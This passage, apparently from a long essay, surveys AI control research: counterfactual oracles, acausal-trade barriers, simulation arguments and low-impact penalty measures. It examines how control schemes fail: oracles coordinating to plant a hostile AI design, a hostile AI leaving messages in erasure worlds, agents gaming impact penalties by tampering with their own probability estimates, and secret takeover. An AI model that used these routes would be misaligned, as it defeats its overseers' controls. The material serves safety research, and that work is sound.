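The fictional company shows how the drift could happen even though each oracle honestly forecasts what would happen if nobody read its own answer. Suppose investors respond to whatever forecast is public, or to the average if there are two. The second oracle starts by forecasting 6. Whenever the first oracle's answer is hidden, the company makes 7.8, so the first oracle learns to forecast 7.8. When the second oracle's answer is hidden, investors see only the 7.8 forecast and the company makes 8.88,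 so the second oracle learns to forecast 8.88. The next forecasts are about 9.5 and 9.9, and later ones approach 10.5. Both devices erase the answers to the same question only once in 10,000 times, and allowing for those cases lowers the final forecast only to about 10.4.

If both firms used the same random event, they would hide their answers together, and both oracles would learn to forecast 6. Every firm with an influential forecast would have to join in.

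Designers could instead condition the forecast on a world without other oracles. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests having a model assume that a random number generator produced the number that means "ignore the predictor's output", but adds that the imagined world should contain no powerful AI systems. Rubi and Johannes note that such a world could be too different from ours for some forecasts to be useful. Nobody knows how to train an oracle for it, because no random event can make the other oracles disappear for a few of the questions. If the imagined world lacked only the oracle itself, people there would still want an answer and might build another one. A reader proposed a world in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions, so building another would be pointless. That world is closer to ours, but nobody knows how to train an oracle for it either.

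These oracles influence one another without trying to. A hostile AI could influence them deliberately by planting messages in the erasure worlds, and oracles might also cooperate through acausal deals.

### What the training data can't settle

Rubi and Johannes worry most that different ways of reasoning can fit the same training data. In historical records, the oracle's forecasts never affected the outcomes. An oracle that predicts what will actually happen would therefore score as well as one that predicts what would happen without its forecast, and developers couldn't tell which they had until people started reading the answers. Erasures help because the oracle trains on questions where its answer would have affected the outcome if the device hadn't hidden it.

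But an oracle can describe an imaginary world and still care about the effect of its answer in the real one. Rubi and Johannes compare it to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman and considers how the answer will affect their standing among friends. Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that ignores any effect its answers might have, but they don't know how to train one. Censoring its data might not work, since the oracle could infer its own existence from the fact that machines can make predictions.

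In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead describe a predictor that learns from a fixed set of data. Its developers never adjust it or choose between versions based on what happened after people used its answers, so no answers need to be hidden. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, a separate program chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit.

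Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C · S in the notation used here. S is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that S is small because serious harm would require very large errors or coordinated errors across many answers, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such errors. The theorem doesn't establish that either number is small. It also covers only a single predictor, and they leave the interaction of several to future work.

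## Can other agents carry influence between the included and the excluded worlds?

Other agents can carry influence between the included and excluded worlds by trading with the restricted agent. The restricted agent is indifferent to what happens in the excluded worlds, so an agent that does care about them can offer it help in the included worlds in return for acting in the excluded ones. Acting there doesn't make the restricted agent any worse off by its own objective, so it has no reason to refuse.

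Suppose the garden has a second machine, whose utility varies only across the tails worlds. After tails, the first machine loses nothing by sowing Sam's lawn, and after heads, the second loses nothing by helping with Ruth's potatoes. If the two can talk before the toss, both gain by agreeing to do this. Sam benefits from this deal, but a second machine whose goal was to pave over his plot could have made the same one.

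The machines may be able to cooperate without communicating, through acausal trade. The online reference entry *Acausal Trade* describes two agents who each guess what the other wants and do it. Both end up better off, even if neither has direct evidence that the other exists. Armstrong became interested because many of his control schemes set AIs against each other, or against AIs that might have existed, and such trades could make those schemes fail.

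### Ten staples for ten paperclips

Armstrong's example has two AIs with no causal contact. Clippy values only paperclips and Stapley values only staples, at one point per item. An AI that cooperates makes 10 of the items the other one values. An AI that defects makes 1 of its own. Clippy's score is the total number of paperclips:

| Clippy's choice | Stapley cooperates | Stapley defects |
|---|---|---|
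| Cooperate | 10 | 0 |
| Defect | 11 | 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever Stapley does, Clippy gets one more paperclip by defecting, so an agent that looks only at what its choice causes will defect. If both reason this way, each scores 1 when it could have scored 10.

Armstrong assumes that Clippy and Stapley are identical apart from their locations and goals, and that both know this and take it into account. Clippy therefore expects Stapley to make the same choice it does. Only two outcomes remain possible, 10 each or 1 each, so both cooperate.

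A weaker resemblance could be enough to make cooperating worthwhile for Clippy. Let Δ be the probability Clippy gives to Stapley cooperating if Clippy cooperates, minus the probability it gives if Clippy defects. The advantage of cooperating is then 10Δ − 1, which is positive when Δ exceeds 0.1.

The agents needn't be copies either. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses programs that read each other's source code before playing a single Prisoner's Dilemma. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can find a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, and neither has to check whether the other is a copy. But Clippy can't read Stapley's code, and Armstrong stresses that a trader in this position can only guess what its partners are like.

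### Taking the profit out of the deal

In *Acausal trade barriers*, Armstrong tries to stop the cooperation by changing the goals of the two AIs and leaving their reasoning alone. Let X be an almost certain event that switches Clippy on. He replaces Clippy's utility p with

p′ = p − E(p | ¬X).

Clippy now counts only the paperclips beyond the number it would expect if it had never been switched on. Stapley's objective is corrected in the same way, using its own event Y.

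If both cooperate, there are 10 paperclips. If X had failed, Stapley wouldn't have known, so it would have made its 10 paperclips anyway. Clippy's corrected score is therefore 10 − 10 = 0. If both defect, Clippy makes one paperclip, which wouldn't exist without it, and scores 1 − 0 = 1. The same calculation applies to Stapley, so both defect.

The subtracted term depends on Clippy's choice, because Clippy treats that choice as evidence of what Stapley does, including in the worlds where Clippy is off. Stapley's contribution therefore appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves only what Clippy makes for itself. For a purely causal reasoner, the subtracted term would be a constant.

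One reader complained that Armstrong had rewritten the payoffs to favour defection and then found that the agents defect. The reply was that the formula removes the gains from any such deal, so the designers don't have to subtract the 10 by hand or know which deals are on offer. Another reader doubted that real cases would be so symmetrical, since staples and paperclips take different resources. Armstrong had assumed symmetry only because it gave him a kind of acausal trade he could model. The cancellation works without symmetry, as long as Stapley can't find out whether Clippy is on.

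The definition of X causes more trouble. A commenter argued that it merely replaces the problem of defining "I" with the problem of defining which event switches "me" on. The reply was that events are easier to define than identities, and that X could fail if, say, someone presses the button and the AI doesn't start. That works for one machine with one button, but not if a backup copy of Clippy starts whenever the button fails. The backup makes a paperclip too, so defecting scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as cooperating, and the barrier no longer favours either.

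The same commenter worried that an agent with this objective would replace every other producer of paperclips with its own subagents to get credit for their output. This would be a problem for an agent whose objective counts whatever it and its subagents make, but it seems less serious for Armstrong's formula. If an independent factory makes 100 paperclips whether or not Clippy is on, those 100 are in the subtracted term, so Clippy gains nothing by replacing the factory with its own.

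### Neighbours and simulators

The cancellation fails if the other agent can find out whether Clippy exists. Suppose Stapley stores its 10 paperclips and later hands them over only if it finds that someone switched Clippy on and that Clippy cooperated. In the world without Clippy, Stapley hands over nothing, so there is nothing to subtract. Cooperation therefore scores 10, and Clippy takes the deal. In *"Fully" acausal trade* (2019), Armstrong says his barrier works against a copy in another universe, which the agent will never meet, but not against a copy in the next room, because the two will interact after they have decided.

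Simulation raises the same problem in a form that is harder to rule out. If powerful beings are simulating the agent, X happens inside their simulation and they can see that it has happened. They can then reward the agent only when it is on, and the subtraction does not cancel this reward. Armstrong's concern is that an agent in the real world, unable to tell whether distant beings are simulating it, will give weight to their wishes just in case, which amounts to acausal trade with them. He doesn't mind a simulated agent obeying its simulators.

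Armstrong proposes to fix this by writing the laws of physics into the goal. The designers ask for human flourishing in a universe that roughly follows known physics and will last for trillions of years, not just for human flourishing. This restricts the utility function to realistic worlds. The agent would dismiss any miracle, however convincing, as a quantum fluke, so it would be useless in a world where miracles did happen. He therefore suggests a softer version, which multiplies the utility of each world w by a realism weight r(w). The weight is close to 1 for plausible worlds and much lower for miraculous or obviously simulated ones.

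Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its world is real and a 99% chance that it is in a simulation. Doing its job yields a utility of 10 if the world is real and nothing otherwise. Obeying the simulators yields 1 in the simulation and nothing in reality.

| Realism weight of the simulation | Expected utility of doing the job | Expected utility of obeying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
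| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.00099 |

With the lower weight, the agent does its job. But if the simulators could offer 1,000 points, obeying would be worth 0.99 again, so Armstrong wants the utility to have an upper limit. Like any factor that multiplies utilities, the weight acts as a change in prior probabilities only if the agent can't influence it. Designers would also have to make sure that ordinary events don't shift the balance between real and simulated worlds much.

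Armstrong accepts that any solution of this kind involves a loss. The agent has to act as if it isn't in a simulation, so if it is in one, it loses what the simulators would have given it. In the example, the agent gives up 0.89 in expected utility, calculated from its own probabilities. Designers who care only about the real world may be happy to accept that loss.

### A message planted in an erasure world

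A counterfactual oracle scores points only when a random device hides its answer, and the argument for its safety assumes that nobody reads a hidden answer. A commenter on Armstrong's work pointed out that a hostile AI might read one. Armstrong spelled out how this could happen with an oracle that forecasts some quantity two days ahead:

1. The device hides the answer. A day later, a hostile AI arises for unrelated reasons and takes over.
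2. The AI controls the quantity that the oracle had to forecast. It makes the forecast come true, but only if the answer contains a message that would lead people to build the AI sooner.
3. The oracle foresees this and writes the message into its answer, perhaps in the last few digits of a number.
4. The oracle can't tell in advance which answers the device will hide, so the same message appears in answers that people read, and they build the AI.

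The hostile AI doesn't have to be likely. Suppose it arises in 1% of erasure worlds and can add 0.05 to the oracle's score there, while altering the last digits lowers the score by 0.0001 in the other 99%. On average, the message adds 0.0005 to the oracle's score and subtracts about 0.0001, so the oracle includes it.

Wei Dai noticed that the scheme requires the AI to reward the oracle without gaining anything in its own world. By the time the AI acts, the device has already hidden the answer, so only the AI's counterpart in a world where people read the message can benefit. Decision theorists call this kind of choice counterfactual mugging. In the standard example, a stranger tosses a coin, it lands tails, and he asks you for a small sum. He explains that if it had landed heads, he would have given you a large sum, provided he had predicted that you would pay on tails. The oracle needs only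 ordinary causal reasoning, since it expects a reward in a world where its score counts.

Nobody knows whether a hostile AI would reward the oracle. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, says he cares intrinsically only about the real world and finds no independent support for norms that would have him act as if he cared about other worlds. He therefore wouldn't reward the oracle, and neither would an AI with the same attitude. But designers can't count on every possible AI sharing that attitude, and if only unfriendly AIs are willing to reward the oracle, it will work for them.

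The message can also travel further back. An oracle that answered a day earlier, and also looks two days ahead, can make the same bargain with the hostile AI, which now arrives early enough to fall within its horizon. Armstrong compares this to a chain of people passing buckets. He first thought that the chain could make a hostile AI arrive sooner but couldn't create one, so there was no danger if none would have arisen without it.

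Several precautions would shorten or break the chain. Oracles could forecast only a few minutes ahead, leaving an AI very little time to take over and deliver a reward. Everyone could agree on a date that no forecast may cross. The commenter who raised the problem came to favour a simpler rule, under which people stop using oracles for N days whenever the device hides an N-day forecast, and "erasure insurance" compensates the clients. The rule protects the past only if people keep to it in the future, and they will badly want answers during those N days.

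Narrower questions also limit the hostile AI's influence. Suppose it arises in 1% of erasure worlds. If operators ask an oracle to write out a message, a typical sample has a 1% chance of being the AI's own text. If they ask only whether some research has more than a 20% chance of succeeding, the AI can shift that chance by about one percentage point and influence a single yes-or-no answer.

### Two oracles and no hostile AI to begin with

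Another comment led Armstrong to withdraw his reassurance that the chain couldn't create a hostile AI. Two counterfactual oracles can create one if separate devices hide their answers. Each oracle's answer includes a design for an AI that would reward the other oracle. When one oracle's answer is hidden by its device, people can usually still read the other's, and they build the AI it describes.

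Suppose each device hides 1% of answers. If no AI intervenes, an honest forecast scores 0.9 and a forecast that contains an AI design scores 0.5. An AI built from the other oracle's design gives a score of 1 to an oracle that also included a design and 0 to one that didn't. The table shows an oracle's average score over the occasions when its device hides its answer.

| This oracle | Other oracle is honest | Other oracle plants a design |
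|---|---|---|
| Is honest | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Plants a design | 0.5 | 0.995 |

Each oracle does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Two causal reasoners that start out honest have no reason to change. But if one oracle can commit itself to planting a design and the other knows this, the other will plant one too, even if it is a purely causal reasoner. Armstrong concludes that making your own oracle a causal reasoner isn't enough, because somebody else may be running a differently designed oracle with weaker security.

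A shared random event, the remedy for honest oracles that learn from one another, would also stop this trade. Armstrong thinks it works only if the oracle is sure that no other oracles exist outside the arrangement. An oracle that merely suspects they exist could design an AI that looks for them and rewards those that did the same.

A commenter described a similar failure in which neither oracle is pursuing a goal. One forecasts share prices and the other forecasts crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself. In the crop oracle's simulation, the share forecasts contain the code of a hostile AI. People run the code, and the AI arranges the harvest so that the yields spell out the same code, which the crop oracle accurately reports. The same happens in the share oracle's simulation with shares and crops swapped, so each forecast is correct given the other. The commenter suggested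 that each oracle should blank out, within its simulation, the output of every process that reasons as it does.

### Refusing every deal

Armstrong's own remedy for trades between oracles is a decision rule that behaves as if no deal were on offer. It mixes causal decision theory with functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses as though it were also settling what its copies and accurate predictors of it will conclude. He calls it anti-FDT, and it has two steps. The oracle supposes that it will give some fixed default answer, d, and works out how everyone who can predict it would respond. It then holds those responses still and picks the answer a that scores best against them:

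choose a to maximise E[score | the oracle gives a, everyone else responds to d].

Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective does something similar when it holds a delicate variable at its default value.

In the two-oracle example, the other oracle has nothing to gain by planting a design for a partner that gives the default answer, so it answers honestly. The first oracle then does best by also answering honestly, which scores 0.9 rather than 0.5, so the trade fails. A cunning partner could still pretend that it will plant a design no matter what, and its creator might have built it to do this. The rule works only if the oracle disregards such commitments and considers what the partner, or its creator, would have wanted if the default answer were all it could get.

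The drawback is that the oracle plans for how others would react to the default, when they will actually react to the answer it gives. Armstrong calls the rule a bad decision theory for any agent that people have successfully aligned, because an agent using it defects even against an exact copy of itself. Such an agent would also want to build a successor that doesn't use the rule. This is tolerable in an oracle that can only answer questions, provided that training hasn't replaced the rule without anyone noticing.

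The rule also requires the oracle to know which oracle it is. If it can't tell itself apart from its copies, it has to decide what all of them should do, and the deals become possible again. Armstrong's solution is to tell the oracle that it is the one in this box, at this time, answering this question, and that it should act as if this were true even if it isn't.

A critic asked why this box would be special to a trained model, since a distant superintelligence could be simulating the model's surroundings, including all its training data. The defence was that the oracle should give zero prior probability to being inside another AI's simulation. This would fail against a superintelligence able to simulate the whole reachable universe, but should work against most others. The critic replied that designers can't add such a prior by writing it into the question, because a simulator can write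 the same words and arrange its simulation so that the answer it wants scores best. That objection seems right for models that people train rather than write by hand, and it applies equally to the realism weight. Both fixes assume that designers can choose what the system believes or values about simulations before it exists, but current training gives them no reliable way to do that.

### Would distant agents cooperate at all?

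These defences matter only if agents would cooperate without contact. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that they shouldn't, even in an everyday Prisoner's Dilemma. In its example, two embezzlers have each authorised a payment of a million dollars to the other, and the paper concludes that causal decision theory gives the correct answer.

The most ambitious form of the opposite view is evidential cooperation in large worlds. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) describes it as the idea that people and other agents can gain by helping similar agents with different values in parts of a large universe they will never reach, because helping is evidence that those agents will help too. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of replies to common objections, argues that the idea has reasonable foundations, however weird it seems.

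In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that this kind of cooperation should change what people or early AIs do, and thinks it probably shouldn't change what advanced AIs do either. On his model of decision-making, an agent's choices plausibly correlate much more strongly with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who don't. If so, agents with different values have little reason to trade with each other. A paperclip maximiser whose choices correlate closely only with those of another paperclip maximiser will make paperclips, as it would have done anyway.

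In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Jim Buhler argues that agents whose decisions match probably have similar values. Just as two animals that look and behave alike usually have a common ancestor, two such agents probably owe the match to shared genes, experiences or design, which also shape their values. The match is also fragile, because even one person's beliefs can depend on her mood and on who is talking to her. Buhler would sooner bet that a person's choice after lunch matches her own choice before lunch than that it matches the choice of a random reasoner elsewhere in the universe. Any matching agents with different values would be very hard to identify, so someone who tried to help them would probably sacrifice her own goals without benefiting them. Buhler wrote this in 2023, says it may not reflect his current views, and thinks DiGiovanni makes the same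 case better.

Proponents think agents could overcome this fragility if many of them arrived at the same simple and natural decision, to commit from now on to the combined values of everyone who makes the same commitment. A critic replied that an agent can intend to help without ensuring that its future self will. When an opportunity to help later requires a sacrifice, the agent's decision is evidence about others who face a similar opportunity, but not obviously about those who once made the general commitment.

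Armstrong also came away from his study of acausal trade thinking that the practical obstacles were more serious than the theoretical ones. Some agents may be too unusual for anyone to guess that they exist, some may have different ideas of a fair bargain, and some will have designers who built them to refuse. Each agent that drops out lowers the return for the rest, so they contribute less too. But there could be so many possible agents that a lot of trade happens anyway.

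Most of this scepticism concerns strangers in distant places, so it is less reassuring about oracles. Two firms might run the same trained model on similar questions in the same week. Clippy needed a Δ of only 0.1 to cooperate, and Δ between two copies of one program could be close to 1. The copies' values would also differ, because each would aim for a high score on its own answer, so each would have something to offer the other.

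## How can an agent's impact be measured against a world without the agent?

An agent can estimate its impact by forecasting the future twice, once assuming that someone switched it on and once assuming that the switch failed, and then measuring how much the forecasts differ. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, divide this task into three problems: choosing the baseline, finding a measure of difference that tracks what people care about, and ensuring that the agent's model of the world can predict both futures.

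### Setting the weight

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's objective as

U = u − μR.

Here u is the score for the agent's task, R is the impact measure and μ is its weight, so μR is the impact penalty. They want u to have an upper limit that the agent can approach fairly easily, and R to have no limit. If u were unlimited, a large enough gain could outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact. Suppose u counted paperclips and μ were 0.01. A plan that made a million paperclips with an impact of a million would score 990,000, more than any modest plan could.

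Now let u range from 0 to 1. Plan A does the job carefully, with u = 0.95 and R = 0.1. Plan B does it perfectly but seizes a country's factories in the process, with u = 1 and R = 50. Doing nothing gives u = 0, and we assume for now that it has no impact.

| Weight μ | Plan A | Plan B | Do nothing | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9.05 | −4,999 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 0.01 | 0.949 | 0.5 | 0 | Plan A |
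| 0.0001 | 0.94999 | 0.995 | 0 | Plan B |

Any weight between about 0.001 and 9.5 leads the agent to pick A, the careful plan. The range is this wide only because A has so little impact. If A had an impact of 48, no weight would lead the agent to pick it. The agent would do nothing at any weight above 0.02 and pick B at any weight below it.

Designers could look for a good weight by starting with a very large one and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that they might take a million steps through the range where the agent does nothing, then step over the safe range into the dangerous one. Naiff and Goel add that the designers might not notice they had left the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they don't.

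### The signal that never arrived

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the set of worlds in which nobody successfully switched the agent on. The switch sends a signal down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. Let X be the event that the signal gets through. The agent compares the probabilities of different futures given X with their probabilities given ¬X. Like the event in a restricted objective, the blockage can be as rare as the designers like, provided it isn't impossible.

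A simpler baseline would be the state of the world when the agent started. But the world also changes without the agent, and Naiff and Goel point out that an agent with this baseline has a reason to stop those changes. For example, if Ruth planted her own potatoes, a gardening machine might dig them up to return the garden to its starting state.

The never-switched-on baseline has a problem too. If the signal fails, people will probably press the switch again. The baseline then contains the same agent, started a little later and doing much the same things, so even a takeover of the world might not count as much of a change. Armstrong and Levinstein think designers could deal with this by adapting Armstrong's barriers to acausal trade, but they don't work out the details.

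The baseline can also reward an agent for cancelling its own good work. Suppose an agent cures cancer. In the baseline the patients die, so the agent could restore the baseline death rate by killing the same number of other people. Naiff and Goel call this the offsetting problem. They don't think all offsetting is bad, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. Offsetting is more dangerous when the agent reverses something it did long ago, because people may have built their plans around the change.

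An agent that is on but idle may also have an impact, contrary to the assumption in the table. In the discussion of Armstrong's early work on reduced impact, a commenter imagined asking an AI whether a certain program ever stops running. The AI foresees that its answer would prove a theorem, which would lead to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Refusing to answer might have an even larger effect, because the researchers would infer that the question was important. Armstrong and Levinstein's sealed box helps here only while nobody outside can tell whether the agent is running.

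### Billions of measurements

The agent can't compare the two sets of worlds one world at a time. Every complete world either contains the running agent or doesn't, so it has a probability of zero given X or given ¬X. Armstrong and Levinstein's first solution is to describe worlds coarsely, by the values of a great many measurements. They suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on every measurement count as the same. Writing V for a full list of values, they propose

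R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

Nobody has to take the measurements, because the agent only estimates how likely each list of values is. The definitions can also be rough. "The Shanghai closing numbers" could mean whatever data arrives on a particular wire, even though that might be noise in a world with no stock exchange. Designers have to leave out anything tied too closely to the switch, such as the agent's own electricity use. The whole county's electricity use would be acceptable if the agent's share were too small to detect.

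The hope is that an agent can't gain much power without disturbing some of the measurements. The number of possible lists of results grows exponentially with the number of measurements, so 300 yes-or-no measurements give more possible lists than there are atoms in the observable universe. An agent looking for a loophole has to satisfy all the constraints at once.

This formula's R can't exceed 1, because it is a difference between two probabilities, but Armstrong and Levinstein say R should have no upper limit. The formula can also give a small R for an enormous change, because it uses only the largest single difference. Suppose that without the agent there are 1,000 equally likely lists, and that the agent replaces them with 1,000 entirely different ones, also equally likely. No list's probability changes by more than 0.001, so R is 0.001, even though none of the original lists is still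 possible. Adding up the differences would fix this, because the total would be 2, the highest possible.

A small chance of a huge disaster can count as a small impact, as a commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* noticed. Adding up the differences in probability wouldn't fix this. If a plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending civilisation and otherwise changes nothing, the differences add up to at most 0.002.

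A sufficiently powerful agent could also take over the world and then hold every measurement at its baseline value. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this, and say the measurements are meant to catch the agent before it begins. Yudkowsky expected an agent with such a penalty to fill the world with tiny machines to force events back onto the baseline path. One reply was that an agent with u between 0 and 1, which can always score 0 by doing nothing, will never accept a total penalty above 1, so it would not release the machines if doing so reliably incurred a larger penalty than that. This reply holds only if doing nothing does score 0, so it fails in the case of the theorem, where silence itself has a large impact.

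### The value of knowing that the agent is on

Armstrong and Levinstein's second approach asks how much someone would learn about the future from hearing that the agent was on. If the agent has a low impact, this fact should be no more informative than many others. They take a large set 𝒰 of utility functions and a large set of facts, and define

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|,

where u′ can be any function in 𝒰 and S any selection of the facts. If one function scores how well Sam's garden suits him, and its expected value is 8 with the gardening machine off and 4 with it on, then R is at least 4.

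Including the facts exposes effects that cancel out on average. Suppose the machine will raise Sam's score by 4 if a coin lands heads and lower it by 4 if it lands tails. The expected change is zero, but once S includes "the coin landed tails", the difference is 4. This measure also handles small chances of disaster better, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million points counts as 1,000.

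The facts in S need to be chosen carefully. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes a voter's breakfast, which should count as low impact. But if S includes the fact that all the other votes split evenly, the breakfast may decide the election, and R is large for any function whose value depends on who wins. The functions also need a common scale, since doubling all of one function's values doubles its contribution to R.

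Armstrong had earlier suggested measuring an agent's impact by how much it changes the importance of other facts. In an ordinary year, the name of the next US president matters more than whether a complicated pattern of lights and sounds could take control of a human mind. If an AI is planning to seize power that year, the pattern matters more. To evade this measure, the AI would have to take over using only facts that would have mattered about as much without it.

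### Traces and shapes

The third approach treats an undetectable agent as one with no impact. If somebody lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, they probably had little effect on the world. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner examining the world, for example, fifty years after the agent was or wasn't switched on. With all the data, the reasoner might always be able to tell whether the agent had been on. So they give it a growing random sample and ask what share of the data, ρ, it needs before the evidence favours one answer by more than ten to one. An agent that has remade the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample is enough to detect it.

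The formula as printed sets R equal to ρ, which must be backwards. A large ρ means the agent is hard to detect, so subtracting μρ would reward the agent for being easy to detect. Setting R to something like 1 − ρ would work as intended.

Even with that correction, how easily an effect can be detected doesn't always match how harmful it is. A harmless monument might remain detectable evidence of the agent for centuries. But if there was already a 20% chance of a pandemic and the agent makes it certain, the pandemic is only five times as likely with the agent as without it, which is below the threshold of ten.

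The last approach ignores what the worlds contain and compares only the shapes of the two probability distributions. Without a powerful AI, the future should be spread over many possibilities, whereas a powerful AI pursuing a goal might concentrate it in a few. The standard way to compare distributions, Kullback–Leibler divergence, doesn't work here. It adds up

P(w | ¬X) · log [P(w | ¬X) / P(w | X)]

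over all worlds w. Any world in which the agent is off has zero probability given X, so the calculation divides by zero and the result is infinite for an idle agent and a world conqueror alike. Armstrong and Levinstein mention some alternatives that stay finite, but leave open whether they would work.

Comparing the shapes of the probability distributions over outcomes with and without the agent requires the least knowledge of the world, but overlooks more changes than the other methods. If peace has a 90% chance and war a 10% chance without the agent, an agent that swaps these probabilities leaves the shape unchanged.

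### A hypothetical expansionist

Armstrong also considered using a second, imaginary agent as a detector. *Detecting agents and subagents* explains that agents are hard to look for directly, because an agent could hide in the movements of the solar system or the activity of the internet, and nobody would know what to look for. A superintelligent AI is much easier to notice when it is having a major effect, such as preparing half the sky for space colonisation.

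The imaginary agent is an expansionist that spreads through space as fast as it can, making some product and tracking whatever it meets. Any other agent with real influence would eventually get in its way, so an agent that the expansionist could safely ignore would almost certainly have little influence.

The designers describe an event Y, with a probability close to zero, that would create the expansionist. The AI they want to control estimates what would follow, so nobody has to build the expansionist. I(X | Y) is the importance of knowing whether the controlled AI is on, given that the expansionist exists, and I(Y | X) is the importance of knowing whether the expansionist exists, given that the controlled AI is on. Armstrong wants I(Y | X) to be far greater than I(X | Y), so that the controlled AI matters much less than the expansionist. He also wants I(X | Y) to be about the same as I(X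 | ¬Y), so that the controlled AI's importance doesn't depend on whether the expansionist exists. He would repeat the test with many different goals for the expansionist, leaving out any that directly concern the controlled AI.

An AI can very easily be much less important than a conqueror of the universe, and Armstrong admits that "far greater" has no precise meaning here. He suggests less extreme comparisons, such as a weaker agent that people could stop, or the death of one person. Under the second, the AI should matter to the future about as much as one person does. All the versions still need a definition of importance. Armstrong doubts that a universal one exists and again substitutes a large set of utility functions.

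### Small causes and the weather

Critics of impact measures often begin with the objection that the world is chaotic, so even a twitch of the thumb can eventually change the weather. If R counted every physical difference, all actions would have nearly the same enormous impact, and the penalty would no longer affect which one the agent chose. The agent might even reason that, since any action would change the weather, it could direct a storm wherever it liked for little extra penalty.

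Armstrong proposes that the agent estimate the probability of an outcome with and without its action, then subtract one from the other. Suppose a hurricane will hit one of 100 towns, and the agent knows that its action will change which one but can't tell how. Each town has a 1% chance of being hit with the agent and a 1% chance without it, so the measured impact is zero. If the agent instead estimated the difference between the two actual outcomes, it would be nearly certain that they differed.

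The calculation still includes harm when the agent can't predict who the victims will be. An agent that released a poison might not know who would fall ill, but it would expect more illness, and one of the measurements could be the number of people in hospital. Effects that the agent can trace, as with the theorem, still count towards the penalty.

*Domesticating reduced impact AIs* describes a setup meant to make a task's effects untraceable. A "master" AI can only write a program for a second AI. After half an hour, a random process either copies the program to the second AI or discards it, with equal probability. If the second AI runs, it has another half hour to make a paperclip before a bomb destroys everything in the box, and a chaotic cloud of antimatter gas outside scrambles what is left. The impact measure R compares the world where the program was copied with the world where it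 was discarded, but only from two hours after the start. As long as the master AI can't trace effects through the chaos, a program that just makes a paperclip has an R of exactly zero.

If the master AI is somewhat cleverer than expected, it can foresee small lasting effects of the paperclip. This raises R and makes the AI more likely to do nothing. Armstrong counts this as a safety feature, although an AI that always did nothing would be useless.

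One reader suggested that the AI might make the paperclip and then secretly take over the universe. Armstrong replied that the AI would know about its own takeover, so the two futures would differ and R would include the difference. The reader answered that the penalty for this difference only had to be smaller than the value of the paperclip. Raising the weight on R would discourage the secret takeover, but it would also discourage making the paperclip, so the designers would again depend on there being a range of weights that prevented the first and still allowed the second.

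### When the agent's model changes

The agent calculates R from its own beliefs, so R can change as the agent learns. Suppose designers penalise the agent for the number of things its actions affect. While its model of the world is crude, most actions seem to affect only a few things, and the penalty works. Later the agent learns enough physics to see that every action affects every particle within reach. All its actions now carry the same penalty, so the penalty no longer influences its choices. Such an agent would pass its tests while it was weak, then become dangerous as it grew more capable. Naiff and Goel note that people's ideas of impact shift in a similar way. For example, someone who loses their faith may stop seeing private blasphemy as a serious act.

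An agent might also change its beliefs on purpose. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that R isn't an ordinary utility function, because it depends on the agent's own probability calculations. If the designers define those calculations as the output of a certain piece of hardware, the agent can alter the hardware. A commenter on the 2013 post described an agent that sets all its probability estimates to zero, which makes R zero and leaves the agent free to do anything. The remedy is to define R by a fixed program, so that tampering with the machine doesn't change what the agent is trying to minimise. But a fixed program can't learn, and designers might overlook another part of the system, such as how it prepares the program's inputs. Naiff and Goel found little research on these problems and consider them as important as the choice of baseline and measure.

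### A yellow light or a war

Armstrong later doubted that any measure could work without some knowledge of human values. He imagined an AI with four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, a red or a blue light. Its developers can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Anyone would call these two outcomes very different, but under a utility function that assigns an astronomical loss to a yellow light in that room and ignores everything else, the war is the low-impact choice. If designers put every possible utility function into the set 𝒰, each harmless action will count as a catastrophe under some function in the set.

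Physical size is also a poor measure of impact. In another of Armstrong's examples, which Naiff and Goel call the orbit imbalance problem, an AI realises that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets in a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. Limiting what the agent can perceive would hide some irrelevant details, such as the positions of air molecules, but might also hide a poisonous gas.

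One critic objected that the yellow-light argument shows only that no measure works for every conceivable utility function, and people often solve problems that have no fully general solution. The critic expected that a capable AI would form sensible concepts and that designers could be justifiably confident in it, though not to one part in a billion, without formally defining a reasonable utility function. Armstrong said his repeated failures had led him to think this definition was the hardest part. Another participant replied that the argument confused changes in utility with changes in what an agent can achieve. Attainable utility, a measure researchers have tested in reinforcement learning, is based on the latter.

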